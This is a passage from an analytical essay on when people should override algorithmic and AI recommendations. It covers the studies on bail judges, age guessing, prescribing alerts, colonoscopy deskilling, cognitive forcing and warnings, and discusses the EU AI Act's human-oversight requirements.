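Most of these studies compare an expert working alone with a formula working alone, so they don't test whether experts should ever override the formula. Someone who is right 60% of the time by herself could still improve on a system that is right 90% of the time if she overrode it only in the few cases where she had good reason to. The bail and hiring studies are better evidence because the people in them could see the recommendation before deciding whether to follow it.

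A person has good reason to override a statistical estimate when they know something relevant about the case that the estimate leaves out. The traditional defence of experts rests on the broader claim that every case is unique. In the 1940s, the personality psychologist Gordon Allport objected to reasoning that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular one has an 80% chance of reoffending. He may have a devoted grandmother and a new job, and somebody who knows this has reason to lower the estimate. Without any such information, 80% is still the best available estimate, because his uniqueness gives no reason to move it up rather than down.

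Meehl gave the best-known example of a justified override. A formula puts the chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight at 90%, but then we learn that he has just broken his leg. It would be unreasonable to keep the 90% estimate. The formula doesn't include broken legs because they are too rare to have shown up in the data, but anyone can see that his leg is broken, and the injury will almost certainly keep him at home.

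The break-even condition shows why this case is special. Suppose that the caseworker is thinking about overriding low scores and can follow one of two rules. Under the first, she sends a visitor only if she has a hospital report that the program lacked. Such reports turn up in 10% of the cases where the low score is wrong and in 0.1% of those where it is right. Under the second, she sends a visitor whenever a parent sounded evasive on the phone, which happens in 40% of the wrong cases and 20% of the right ones. (All these numbers are invented.) Out of 1,000 low scores, of which 950 are right:

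| | Hospital report | Evasive parent |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes corrected | 5 | 20 |
| Right answers spoiled | About 1 | 190 |
| Break-even point | 0.99 | 0.67 |

A hospital report is a broken-leg cue. A child-protection worker who overrides the program only when she has one will leave most of its mistakes uncorrected, but she will almost never be wrong to override it. A parent's evasiveness is weaker evidence than it feels, because plenty of people are evasive with child-protection agencies. Acting on it is justified if it corrects 20 mistakes for 190 wasted visits and missing a child is 20 times as bad as wasting a visit, but not if the two are about equally bad.

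Meehl thought clinicians found "broken legs", the unusual facts that justify overriding a prediction, far too often. The results for bail judges suggest he was right about most people, but the best tenth of the judges are evidence that such facts do exist. As a group, these judges did better than a model built to predict their decisions from the data the algorithm had, so they were probably using something outside that data. The call workers who could look up a family's true history also had information the algorithm lacked, because its score was based on a faulty history.

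### Algorithm aversion

People can also reject good advice because they have seen it fail. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called this *algorithm aversion*. In some of their experiments, people forecast how well business students would do, and chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or on a statistical model's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less willing to choose it than those who hadn't, even when they had also seen it do better than a person.

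Automation bias lowers *h* because people accept wrong recommendations, while the opposite failure, algorithm aversion, raises *f* because they reject right ones. Either failure lowers the break-even point. The same person might well show both, trusting a program for months without checking it and then refusing to use it after one embarrassing error.

Seeing an algorithm make mistakes doesn't always lead people to reject more of its good advice. In Shaw and Nave's study, participants who received pay and feedback saw the chatbot fail, yet they rejected fewer of its correct answers than the other participants did. The pay may have helped. The chatbot also explained its answers, which gave participants something to check that a forecast without an explanation does not provide.

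*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, July 2026) reports an experiment on what people do after advice that seems absurd to them. (A DGP is a data-generating process, here whatever produces the AI's advice.) Each of the 377 participants saw 160 photographs of faces and gave the probability that each person was over 21. After each answer, an AI assistant announced either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and the participant could revise the answer.

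The AI was right about 76% of the time. If a probability above 50% counts as a vote for "over 21", the participants were right 61.8% of the time before the advice and 66.2% after it. If they had always followed the AI, their final accuracy would have been about ten percentage points higher. Telling half of them how accurate the AI was made no real difference to their final accuracy.

In the published figures, people's first answers agreed with the AI's on 62.5% of the faces. There were only two possible answers, so whenever the person and the AI disagreed, one of them was right. Out of every 100 faces, the AI was right and the person wrong on about 26, and the reverse was true on 11 or 12. Anyone who disagreed with the AI should therefore have expected it to be right more than two times in three. In terms of the condition, a person who always kept her own answer would have *h* ≈ 0.49 and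 *f* ≈ 0.34, which gives a break-even point of 0.59, well below the AI's accuracy of 0.76.

Kovach and colleagues then looked at cases where the AI had apparently made an obvious mistake. In these cases, a participant was at least 90% sure of one answer, the AI gave the other, and the participant moved her estimate by 5 points or less. On the next face, participants changed their answer 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% otherwise.

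Most of that difference probably comes from who these people were, rather than from algorithm aversion. Each of these occasions requires a participant to have barely changed her answer, so people who rarely change their minds produce more of them. These people are also less likely to change their minds about the next face, whatever the AI has just told them. When the researchers compared each participant with herself and adjusted for how sure she was, the gap shrank to less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Participants also only believed the AI had made mistakes, since nobody told them whether it had been wrong, and this is a much weaker trigger for aversion than watching a model fail.

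### Can rejecting advice be a heuristic response?

Someone who already has her own first answer, like the caseworker who felt at once that somebody should visit, can reject a recommendation just by sticking with that answer. In the age experiment, participants answered before seeing the advice and could keep their answer by leaving a slider where it was, which they did in 78.6% of the rounds. They agreed with the AI in only 62.5% of the rounds, so they must have left their answer unchanged in at least four out of every ten disagreements. People who took longer after seeing the advice were more likely to change their answer, as we would expect if keeping it was the low-effort default. Kovach and colleagues rightly warn that this is weak evidence, because moving a slider also takes time.

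Bail judges' decisions provide better evidence. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while out on bail, the less skilled judges became much more likely to detain people whom the algorithm rated as low risk. The earlier case revealed almost nothing about these other defendants, and the judges' decisions did not become more accurate. The increase in detention was largest for defendants who resembled the typical person arrested for a violent crime.

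These overrides look much like the standard errors on reasoning problems, such as answering "Paul is a doctor", but their consequences are worse. The judge seems to remember a vivid earlier case, see that the defendant fits a stereotype, and neglect the base rate, even though the program has printed it on the page. But the court records contain only what the judges decided, so we can't rule out that a judge thought hard about the earlier case and drew the wrong lesson from it.

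A fairly simple experiment could test whether rejection can be a default. Experimenters would show some people the recommendation before they see the case and others after they have given their own answer, and would hurry half of each group. If people in a hurry fall back on whatever came first, hurrying should make the first group accept more recommendations and the second group reject more, whether or not the recommendations are right.

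## What must a person know, and be free to do, to override a system?

Prescribing software alerts doctors when a dose looks wrong, and sometimes the alert is wrong. To override it well, a doctor needs to know the *domain* (enough medicine to choose a dose without help), the *system* (where and how the software tends to err), and the *case* (facts about the patient that the software lacks). If she lacks any of these, she may accept a bad recommendation, though the reason differs for each.

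### A wrong dose alert

In an invented case, a man of 80 who weighs 72 kg arrives in hospital badly dehydrated. His doctor prescribes a blood thinner that leaves the body through the kidneys, so patients whose kidneys work poorly need only half the usual dose. Doctors can estimate how well the kidneys work from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when they don't. A standard formula for men is

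$$\text{clearance} = \frac{(140 - \text{age}) \times \text{weight}}{72 \times \text{creatinine}},$$

where clearance is the number of millilitres of blood that the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute. On arrival the man's creatinine was 2.4 milligrams per decilitre, which gives a clearance of 25. The cut-off for this drug is 30, so the program tells the doctor to halve the dose.

But that blood test is three days old. The man has since had plenty of fluids, and his creatinine has settled at 1.2, which gives a clearance of 50. He now needs the full dose, and a half dose could leave him with a blood clot. The laboratory phoned the new result to the ward, where a nurse wrote it in the paper notes, but the program is still using the old result.

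If the doctor hasn't read the notes, she doesn't know enough about the case to detect a problem with the alert, so she has no reason to override it.

Suppose she has read them but doesn't know where the program gets its figures. The alert strikes her as odd for a man whose kidneys have recovered. She assumes the alert takes the new result into account and was triggered by something else, so she halves the dose. She detected the conflict but resolved it wrongly because she didn't know that her information was better than the program's.

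Or suppose she knows that the program is using an old result, but can't remember the formula or the cut-off. She has good reason to reject the half dose, but this time she lacks the mindware to work out what should replace it. The half dose may even seem the safer guess.

These failures partly overlap. A doctor who had never learned that the drug leaves the body through the kidneys wouldn't see why the new result mattered, so knowing too little medicine can prevent her from noticing a problem as well as from solving it.

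Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Lyell and others in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8%, compared with no advice. One reason for the commission errors was that students, like the doctor who hadn't read the notes, looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

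Knowing that a system errs doesn't always make people more critical of it. Jovchevski and colleagues mention an experiment by Dzindolet and others in which participants learned that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had. Being told why the aid might err made them trust it more. People may also fail to use what they know. Jovchevski and colleagues imagine a loan officer who thinks that an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, though he isn't confident. A program rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that its data include too few people who live on gig work, so he has reason to think its average record doesn't apply here, but he defers anyway because the program has usually been right.

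### Can people lose the skill they need?

Domain knowledge may also fade if people stop using it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. She looks partly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Her *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged over 27 years' experience. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with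 those done without AI in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change, to let the doctors get used to the system.

The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

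The difference is unlikely to be chance, but the AI may not have caused it. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that busier and more tired doctors might have found fewer growths anyway. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, doubts that the adjustments removed every difference between the two groups of patients. She also notes that the study lacks data on how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can considerably affect what they find.

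The examinations with AI are another reason for caution. Their detection rate was 25.3%, above the 22.4% without AI but below the old rate of 28.4%. Trials have found that such systems raise detection by about 8 points, so if AI had harmed only the doctors' unaided work, we might expect their assisted work to beat the old rate. A heavier workload or different patients would lower both rates, with and without AI. But the gap between 25.3% and 28.4% could be due to chance, or, as Budzyń and colleagues suspect, the trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it.

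Osmani also wonders whether anyone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues similarly think that doctors who come to rely on AI may be less motivated and focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when they used AI. If this is right, the doctors still knew how to find the growths but weren't searching as hard, which would be closer to a change in disposition than to a loss of mindware.

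In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) take a more favourable view, which they call *skill reallocation*. Doctors who can count on the AI to spot growths may pay more attention to other work, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. The idea is plausible, but Budzyń and colleagues didn't measure whether the doctors did this other work better. In a reply printed with the letter, they described their own study as "hypothesis-generating".

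A Norwegian trial found no lasting decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
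| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was reliably worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after using AI were between 0.76 and 1.12 times the odds before. The Norwegian results therefore make a lasting fall as large as Budzyń and colleagues' best estimate (0.69) unlikely, but a smaller one remains possible. The result for the inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret because they were still learning. An average of 17 months passed between their first and last phases, so practice could have hidden some loss of skill.

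Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days but still used it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone. People may be less vigilant only while they expect to have it back soon.

*Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians, Budzyń's. By contrast, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with AI performed better later, but they studied only six endoscopists.

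### What checking teaches

Whether people build a skill while using a system may depend on how often they check its answers. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026), a preprint from October, models this idea mathematically. In the model, people judge whether some evidence supports a claim while they can see an AI assistant's verdict, and then read a correct explanation from another source. In one example, the claim is that a sports drink helps adults who rarely exercise, but the only trial was in trained athletes. The assistant's verdict is that the evidence is insufficient. A user can copy this verdict or check for herself whether the trial studied the right people.

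In the model, people check less often when the assistant seems more reliable. If they hear that its reliability is *ρ*₀, and *m* of the *n* verdicts they have seen were right, its perceived reliability is

$$\hat\rho = \frac{\kappa\rho_0 + m}{\kappa + n},$$

where *κ* is the number of verdicts that they treat the original statement as being worth. Suppose a user hears that the assistant is wrong one time in five, gives this the weight of 10 verdicts, and then sees 20 correct verdicts in a row. Perceived reliability rises from 0.8 to (8 + 20)/30 ≈ 0.93. She now expects an error about one time in fifteen, so she checks less.

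Each check strengthens a person's memory of the rule she applied, even if she gets the check wrong, because the explanation then corrects her. If she reads the explanation without having checked, she learns much less, and what she does learn fades between uses. An assistant that is always right may therefore teach people less than one that makes mistakes. Trattner also predicts that warning people about the assistant's errors will improve their later judgment without it, even if the assistant never makes any. The warning should add nothing if the task already forces people to check.

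In Trattner's simulations, people checked 16% of claims when they believed, correctly, that the assistant was always right, 40% when they had heard a false warning that it made errors, and 57% when it did make errors. Ninety days later, the median improvement in their unaided accuracy was 2.4 percentage points from the false warning, 3.6 from the real errors, and 5.8 from a task that forced them to check.

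Nobody has tested the model. Its results come from simulated people who learn the way Trattner assumes real people do. He also says it doesn't cover the loss of existing skills, so it can't explain what happened in Poland. The model also requires a correct explanation after every claim, which a caseworker may never get after closing a file.

Some experimental evidence supports the general idea, though. Trattner cites a trial by Bastani and others in which school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse in a later exam without it than students who had practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

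### Time, workload and blame

A doctor may have all three kinds of knowledge and still follow a wrong alert. Her willingness to override depends partly on how much she enjoys thinking, but also on how much time she has and what happens to her if she is wrong.

Time pressure can make deference more harmful without making it more common. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Rosbach and others in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI, the experts replaced their own figure with the AI's, which improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse. Time pressure didn't increase the number of harmful changes, but the ones made under it reduced accuracy by much more.

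Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors caused by an unreasonable workload shouldn't count as automation bias. This seems fair, because someone who has no time to check a recommendation hasn't neglected to check it. It also means an employer can't expect to prevent such errors by teaching people about bias.

What employers and regulators punish also affects whether people override a system. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, many didn't consider risk-assessment programs particularly reliable, but preferred to use them because this reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Doctors who prescribe against the recommendations of NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, may get a reputation for overprescribing and could even lose their licence. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*,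 a position paper of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, warns that clinicians may defer to AI because its recommendation seems easier to defend than their own judgment, especially if they are inexperienced or short of time.

A little algebra shows how much difference blame can make. Suppose that a doctor thinks an alert is wrong with probability *q*. She would receive blame *B*ₒ for wrongly overriding it and *B*ₐ for wrongly accepting it. She can expect less blame by overriding only if

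$$(1-q)B_o < qB_a, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad q > \frac{B_o}{B_o + B_a}.$$

If wrongly overriding an alert and wrongly following it would harm the patient equally, a doctor should override whenever she is more than 50% sure that the alert is wrong. If the hospital blames her equally for both mistakes, she also has a reason to do so. But if it blames her nine times as much for a wrong override, she has to be more than 90% sure before overriding reduces her expected blame. If she wants to avoid blame, she will then follow some alerts that she believes are probably wrong.

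Accountability can also make people more careful, depending on what they have to answer for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had participants do simulated flight tasks with an imperfect automated aid. Those held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of omission and commission. A hospital that makes doctors justify every override, but never an acceptance, holds them accountable only for disagreeing with the program, so they can comply by accepting every recommendation without checking it.

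### When overriding becomes the habit

With drug alerts, the usual problem is that clinicians override too easily. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006) and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of safety alerts. The usual explanation is *alert fatigue*, in which people see so many unimportant alerts that they stop paying attention. A doctor who has dismissed thirty harmless warnings in a morning may dismiss the next one before she has read it. Overriding has become her heuristic response, so to accept an alert she would have to stop herself from dismissing it.

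A high override rate isn't necessarily bad, because many alerts are irrelevant. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), Karen Nanji and colleagues studied whether doctors' overrides were appropriate. Doctors overrode about 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of kidney-function alerts. The researchers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. So out of every 100 alerts of each kind, doctors wrongly dismissed about 6 allergy alerts and 69 kidney alerts. They may have been reacting to alerts in general rather than to the content of each one, though the two rates alone aren't enough to prove this.

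The doctor could have given her 80-year-old patient the right dose by clicking the alert away without reading it. But if she did the same for her next patient and his kidneys really were failing, he would get twice the dose he needed.

### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, turns some of these conditions into duties for *high-risk* AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, credit, policing and medicine. Article 14 requires the companies that provide these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output. Article 26 requires the organisations that use the systems to assign oversight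 to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A dose alert that only follows fixed rules written by people may not count as AI under the Act.

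Article 14 deals mainly with knowledge of the system, and the "competence" in Article 26 presumably includes knowledge of the domain. Neither article guarantees the doctor access to the nurse's note, ten minutes to read it, or protection if she overrides the alert and turns out to be wrong. A court might decide that "support" and "authority" cover some of this.

The competence the law requires could also be hard to maintain. Trattner points out that human oversight assumes people can judge an AI's output, and that those who judge well only with the AI's help are the least able to tell when it is wrong.

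### Can people do what the law asks?

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies like these for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that they assume people can oversee algorithms, although the evidence suggests that people can't. He also thinks the policies do harm, because they make faulty algorithms seem safe to adopt and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the damage. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm, produce evidence that any human oversight works, and get public approval before using it.

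The study of bail judges supports him, since most of them did worse than the algorithm. But people can sometimes oversee algorithms well. Some judges beat the algorithm, child-protection workers with access to families' records were more likely to override wrong scores than right ones, and Shaw and Nave's participants became more selective when they received pay and feedback. People's success seems to depend partly on their information and incentives, which organisations can change. A defender of the Act could therefore say that it requires suppliers and employers to help people become able to oversee algorithms, rather than assuming they already are.

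Green could answer that people who know about automation bias may still be unable to resist it, since training about the bias only partly worked in Skitka's earlier research. An employer might also try to satisfy Article 26 by sending staff on a short course and changing nothing else.

Another defence of the Act is that somebody should have the power to override a system for the sake of rare "broken leg" cases, even if people use that power badly on average. This is reasonable where a mistake could kill someone. But a hospital can't tell whether its doctors are catching such cases or just clicking alerts away unless it examines a sample of their overrides, as Nanji and colleagues did. Green wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence before they rely on human oversight.

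## Which changes to the system or the training help people override?

The makers of a dose-alert program could help doctors override its mistakes by making them think before they accept an alert, teaching them more about the drugs or the program, or having the program explain its advice. Any of these could also do harm. If every alert carried the words "This program makes mistakes", doctors might reject more of the wrong alerts but also more of the right ones, and if the program were usually right, their patients could be worse off. A good remedy doesn't just make people more suspicious of all advice. It makes them more selective about which advice they reject, as pay and feedback did in Shaw and Nave's third experiment.

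### Forcing people to think

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept an answer. It comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to catch mistakes in a first diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that such measures improve diagnoses more than teaching doctors about bias does. They tested whether similar measures would reduce over-reliance on AI.

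The study's 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals. In the rest, it recommended replacing an ingredient that contained little carbohydrate.

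Each participant used two of several designs. One had no AI. Two showed the AI's recommendation immediately, with an explanation of how much carbohydrate each replacement would cut and how similar it would taste. One of these two also showed the AI's confidence level when it was unsure. In the three forcing designs, people had to click a button to see the recommendation, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer by themselves first.

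The table gives the percentage of meals for which people picked the right ingredient to remove. The middle row is an estimate from the other two. For example, the estimate for cognitive forcing is (57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 ≈ 67.

| | No AI | Recommendation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals where the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
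| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people using a forcing design followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the recommendation immediately. They also picked the right ingredient more often, but they still did much worse than people with no AI, so forcing undid less than half of the harm from the wrong recommendations.

Over all the meals, forcing made almost no difference. On these estimates, what people gained when the AI was wrong they mostly lost when it was right, because they were then about 5 percentage points less accurate and the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. That loss could be due to chance. If it is real, forcing improves decisions only when

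$$0.19(1-p) > 0.05p, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p < \frac{0.19}{0.19 + 0.05} \approx 0.79,$$

where *p* is the probability that the system is right. In 1,000 recommendations from a system that is right 95% of the time, forcing would correct about 10 mistakes and cost people about 48 right answers. People might treat such an accurate system differently, but a hospital should be wary of forcing doctors to think about every alert from a very good program.

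The three forcing designs didn't differ reliably from one another. People who only had to wait may have come up with their own answers in the meantime, as Buçinca and colleagues had expected.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that people disliked the designs that helped them most, but the evidence for this is mixed. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). They also trusted and liked these designs slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. The clearest finding is that people who trusted and liked the AI more did worse when it was wrong. This may have little to do with the designs, because people who trust an AI tend to rate it highly and also to follow its mistakes.

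People who enjoy thinking (a high *need for cognition*) seemed to benefit more from forcing, but only on the harder part of the task. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their success at picking the ingredient to remove from 8% to 29%, and everyone else's from 9% to 26%. To get the whole answer right, people also had to find the best replacement, which meant weighing carbohydrate against flavour. Forcing raised success at getting the whole answer right from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy thinking. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Perhaps forcing led both groups to notice the AI's mistake, but only people who enjoy thinking made the effort to find the best answer.

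Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to be violent. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. Stopping to think may give people no reason to reject such a recommendation, because they can't check whether a patient will be violent next year the way participants in the meals experiment could check a photograph for bread that the AI had missed.

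### Answering first

If a program prompts the caseworker for her own judgment before it shows a risk score, she can compare the two. On De Neys's model, that should make her more likely to stop and think when they disagree.

Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, tried this with the bat-and-ball problem and the Monty Hall problem. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, then opens one of the other doors to show that it is empty. Switching to the remaining door wins two times in three, because the first door hides the prize only one time in three, but most people think switching makes no difference.

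Of the 130 participants, 50 had no help, and 33.0% of their answers were correct. Another 41 could get ChatGPT's help straight away by clicking on a ready-made question, and 48.8% of their answers were correct. The other 39 could first answer by themselves, which nearly all of them did, and then saw the same puzzle with ChatGPT available. They got 38.5% right the first time and 66.7% the second time.

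ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so the experiment shows people revising their own wrong answers but can't show whether answering first helps anyone reject bad advice.

It is also unclear whether answering first made people think harder. They clicked on an average of 1.33 questions each, compared with 0.63 for people who had ChatGPT from the start. Out of two puzzles, they solved 0.67 more than people with no help did, while people who had ChatGPT from the start solved 0.32 more. In both groups, then, each click went with about half an extra correct answer:

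$$\frac{0.67}{1.33} \approx \frac{0.32}{0.63} \approx 0.5.$$

We would expect this if answering first only made people ask for help more often. Hussein Keke and colleagues suggest that people asked more because they had noticed a conflict. But they hadn't seen ChatGPT's answer until they clicked, so they couldn't have noticed a conflict with it. They may have doubted their own answer, or thought the puzzle had reappeared because they got it wrong. If ChatGPT had given wrong answers, asking more often could have made people less accurate.

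Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested the same sequence with wrong advice. They modelled their task on RisCanvi, a program that officials in Catalonia use to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. The officials see its rating first and then confirm or change it, and they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time.

In the first experiment, 150 participants read witness statements about three defendants and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. They also saw ratings that they believed came from an AI system. These ratings fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half of the participants saw the AI's rating before giving their own, and the others gave their own first.

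In the third case, 66.2% of those who answered first were right before they saw the AI's rating, but only 43.2% were right after they saw it. Among people who saw the rating first, 34.2% gave the right answer when they confirmed or changed it. The remaining 9-point advantage for answering first could be due to chance.

These people had a good answer of their own to compare with the AI's, but many gave it up. Few participants accepted the AI's wrong rating outright (10 of the 74 who answered first, and 15 of the other 76). The others who got it wrong chose "medium". They seem to have noticed the conflict between the witnesses and the AI and compromised.

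When the AI was right, people benefited from seeing its rating early. Of those who saw it first, 63.2% judged both of the first two defendants correctly, compared with 35.1% of people who hadn't yet seen it.

Answering first may also make people reject good advice. In Kovach and colleagues' experiment on guessing ages from photographs, everyone answered first, and most would have done better by always following the AI. Agudo and colleagues describe a study by Grgić-Hlača and others in which participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend and then saw a program's prediction. Participants knew the program was right 68% of the time, but they changed their own prediction in only a minority of cases. But Green and Chen found that people who estimated a defendant's risk before seeing an algorithm's estimate were more accurate than people who saw the algorithm's estimate first.

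These results needn't conflict. Answering before seeing the recommendation helps people keep their own judgment, which is useful if they have information the system lacks and harmful if they are mostly guessing. Answering first therefore makes more sense for a caseworker who has just spoken to the family than for someone guessing a stranger's age.

### Training that improves first answers

Training can give people knowledge they lack, which waiting and answering first do not, and it may remove the need for an override. In 2021 Esther Boissin, De Neys and colleagues gave people a short explanation of how to solve the bat-and-ball problem. Many of them then solved similar problems correctly even when they had to give a quick first answer. In Stanovich's terms, the rule had become more automatic.

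Such training should also help people override recommendations, if they have learned the rule that the recommendation breaks. Someone who immediately thinks of "5 cents" has a strong competing answer when a chatbot tells her that the ball costs 10 cents. The training should also make her more selective about which recommendations she overrides, because she can recognise a right answer as easily as a wrong one.

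But this kind of training is narrow. Learning to solve the bat-and-ball problem doesn't teach a doctor how to estimate kidney function, so she would need separate training for each rule that her work requires. For some decisions, there is no rule to teach. A caseworker can learn which facts predict that a child is in danger, but she can't learn a calculation that shows whether a given family needs a visit.

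### Warnings about a system's errors

People can also learn about the system itself, most simply that it makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked students to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether pictures of tissue showed more dark or light cells. An AI system advised them on 60 pictures and was wrong on the ten with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

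In the first experiment, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. On pictures the AI got wrong, the first group made errors 13% of the time, the second 20% and the third 29%. Only the difference between the first and third groups was reliable, and only in the second half of the task. The three groups did about equally well on pictures the AI got right.

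Students accepted fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting more right ones, which is what we want from a remedy. But the task made this unusually easy, because anyone could look at the picture and see which colour was more common. If they hadn't been able to check the AI's answers themselves, a warning might have made them reject right and wrong recommendations alike.

The warning may have prevented the complacency that develops when people work with a mostly reliable aid. Students who had read nothing about accuracy followed the AI's mistakes more and more as the task went on, while the "20% wrong" group stayed about equally cautious throughout. The warning doesn't seem to have worked by telling students something they wouldn't otherwise have known. Afterwards, those who had read nothing about accuracy estimated that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the true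 17% than the "20% wrong" group's estimate of 27%.

Warnings also have limits. In a third experiment, Vicente and Matute found that people who had the AI and a warning still made more errors than people without the AI.

A warning can make people check more without making them choose better. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, mostly students, to imagine that they were personnel managers and choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, with the help of a dashboard that rated the applicants. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third applicant because it didn't recognise the title of their degree. Participants could find these mistakes only by opening the applicants' profiles.

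About a third of the participants read that similar systems had made errors and that they should check all the relevant information. When filling the first job, they opened an average of 15.2 detailed pages, compared with 8.3 for people who had read only a basic description of the dashboard. But they didn't choose reliably better applicants:

| Suitable applicants chosen, out of five | No warning | Warning |
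|---|---|---|
| First job | 4.10 | 4.39 |
| Second job | 4.46 | 4.39 |

They did feel they had decided better, which is a little worrying because a personnel manager who has read twice as many pages may defend a bad choice with more confidence.

The warning could not have helped much, because people without it already chose more than four of the five suitable applicants. It was also vague. For the second job, the only reliable increase in checking was that people read more of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot about their personalities, but the mistakes were elsewhere. With the warning "The dashboard may not recognise some degree titles", they would have known where to look. Similarly, "This alert may rely on an old blood test" should help a doctor more than "This alert may be wrong", and give her less reason to doubt the alerts that use today's results.

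Another third of the participants read that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to explain their reasoning. This had no reliable effect on their checking or choices, although accountability for accuracy had reduced errors in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's flight simulation. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in experiments may expect somebody to evaluate them whatever the instructions say, so an extra reminder adds little.

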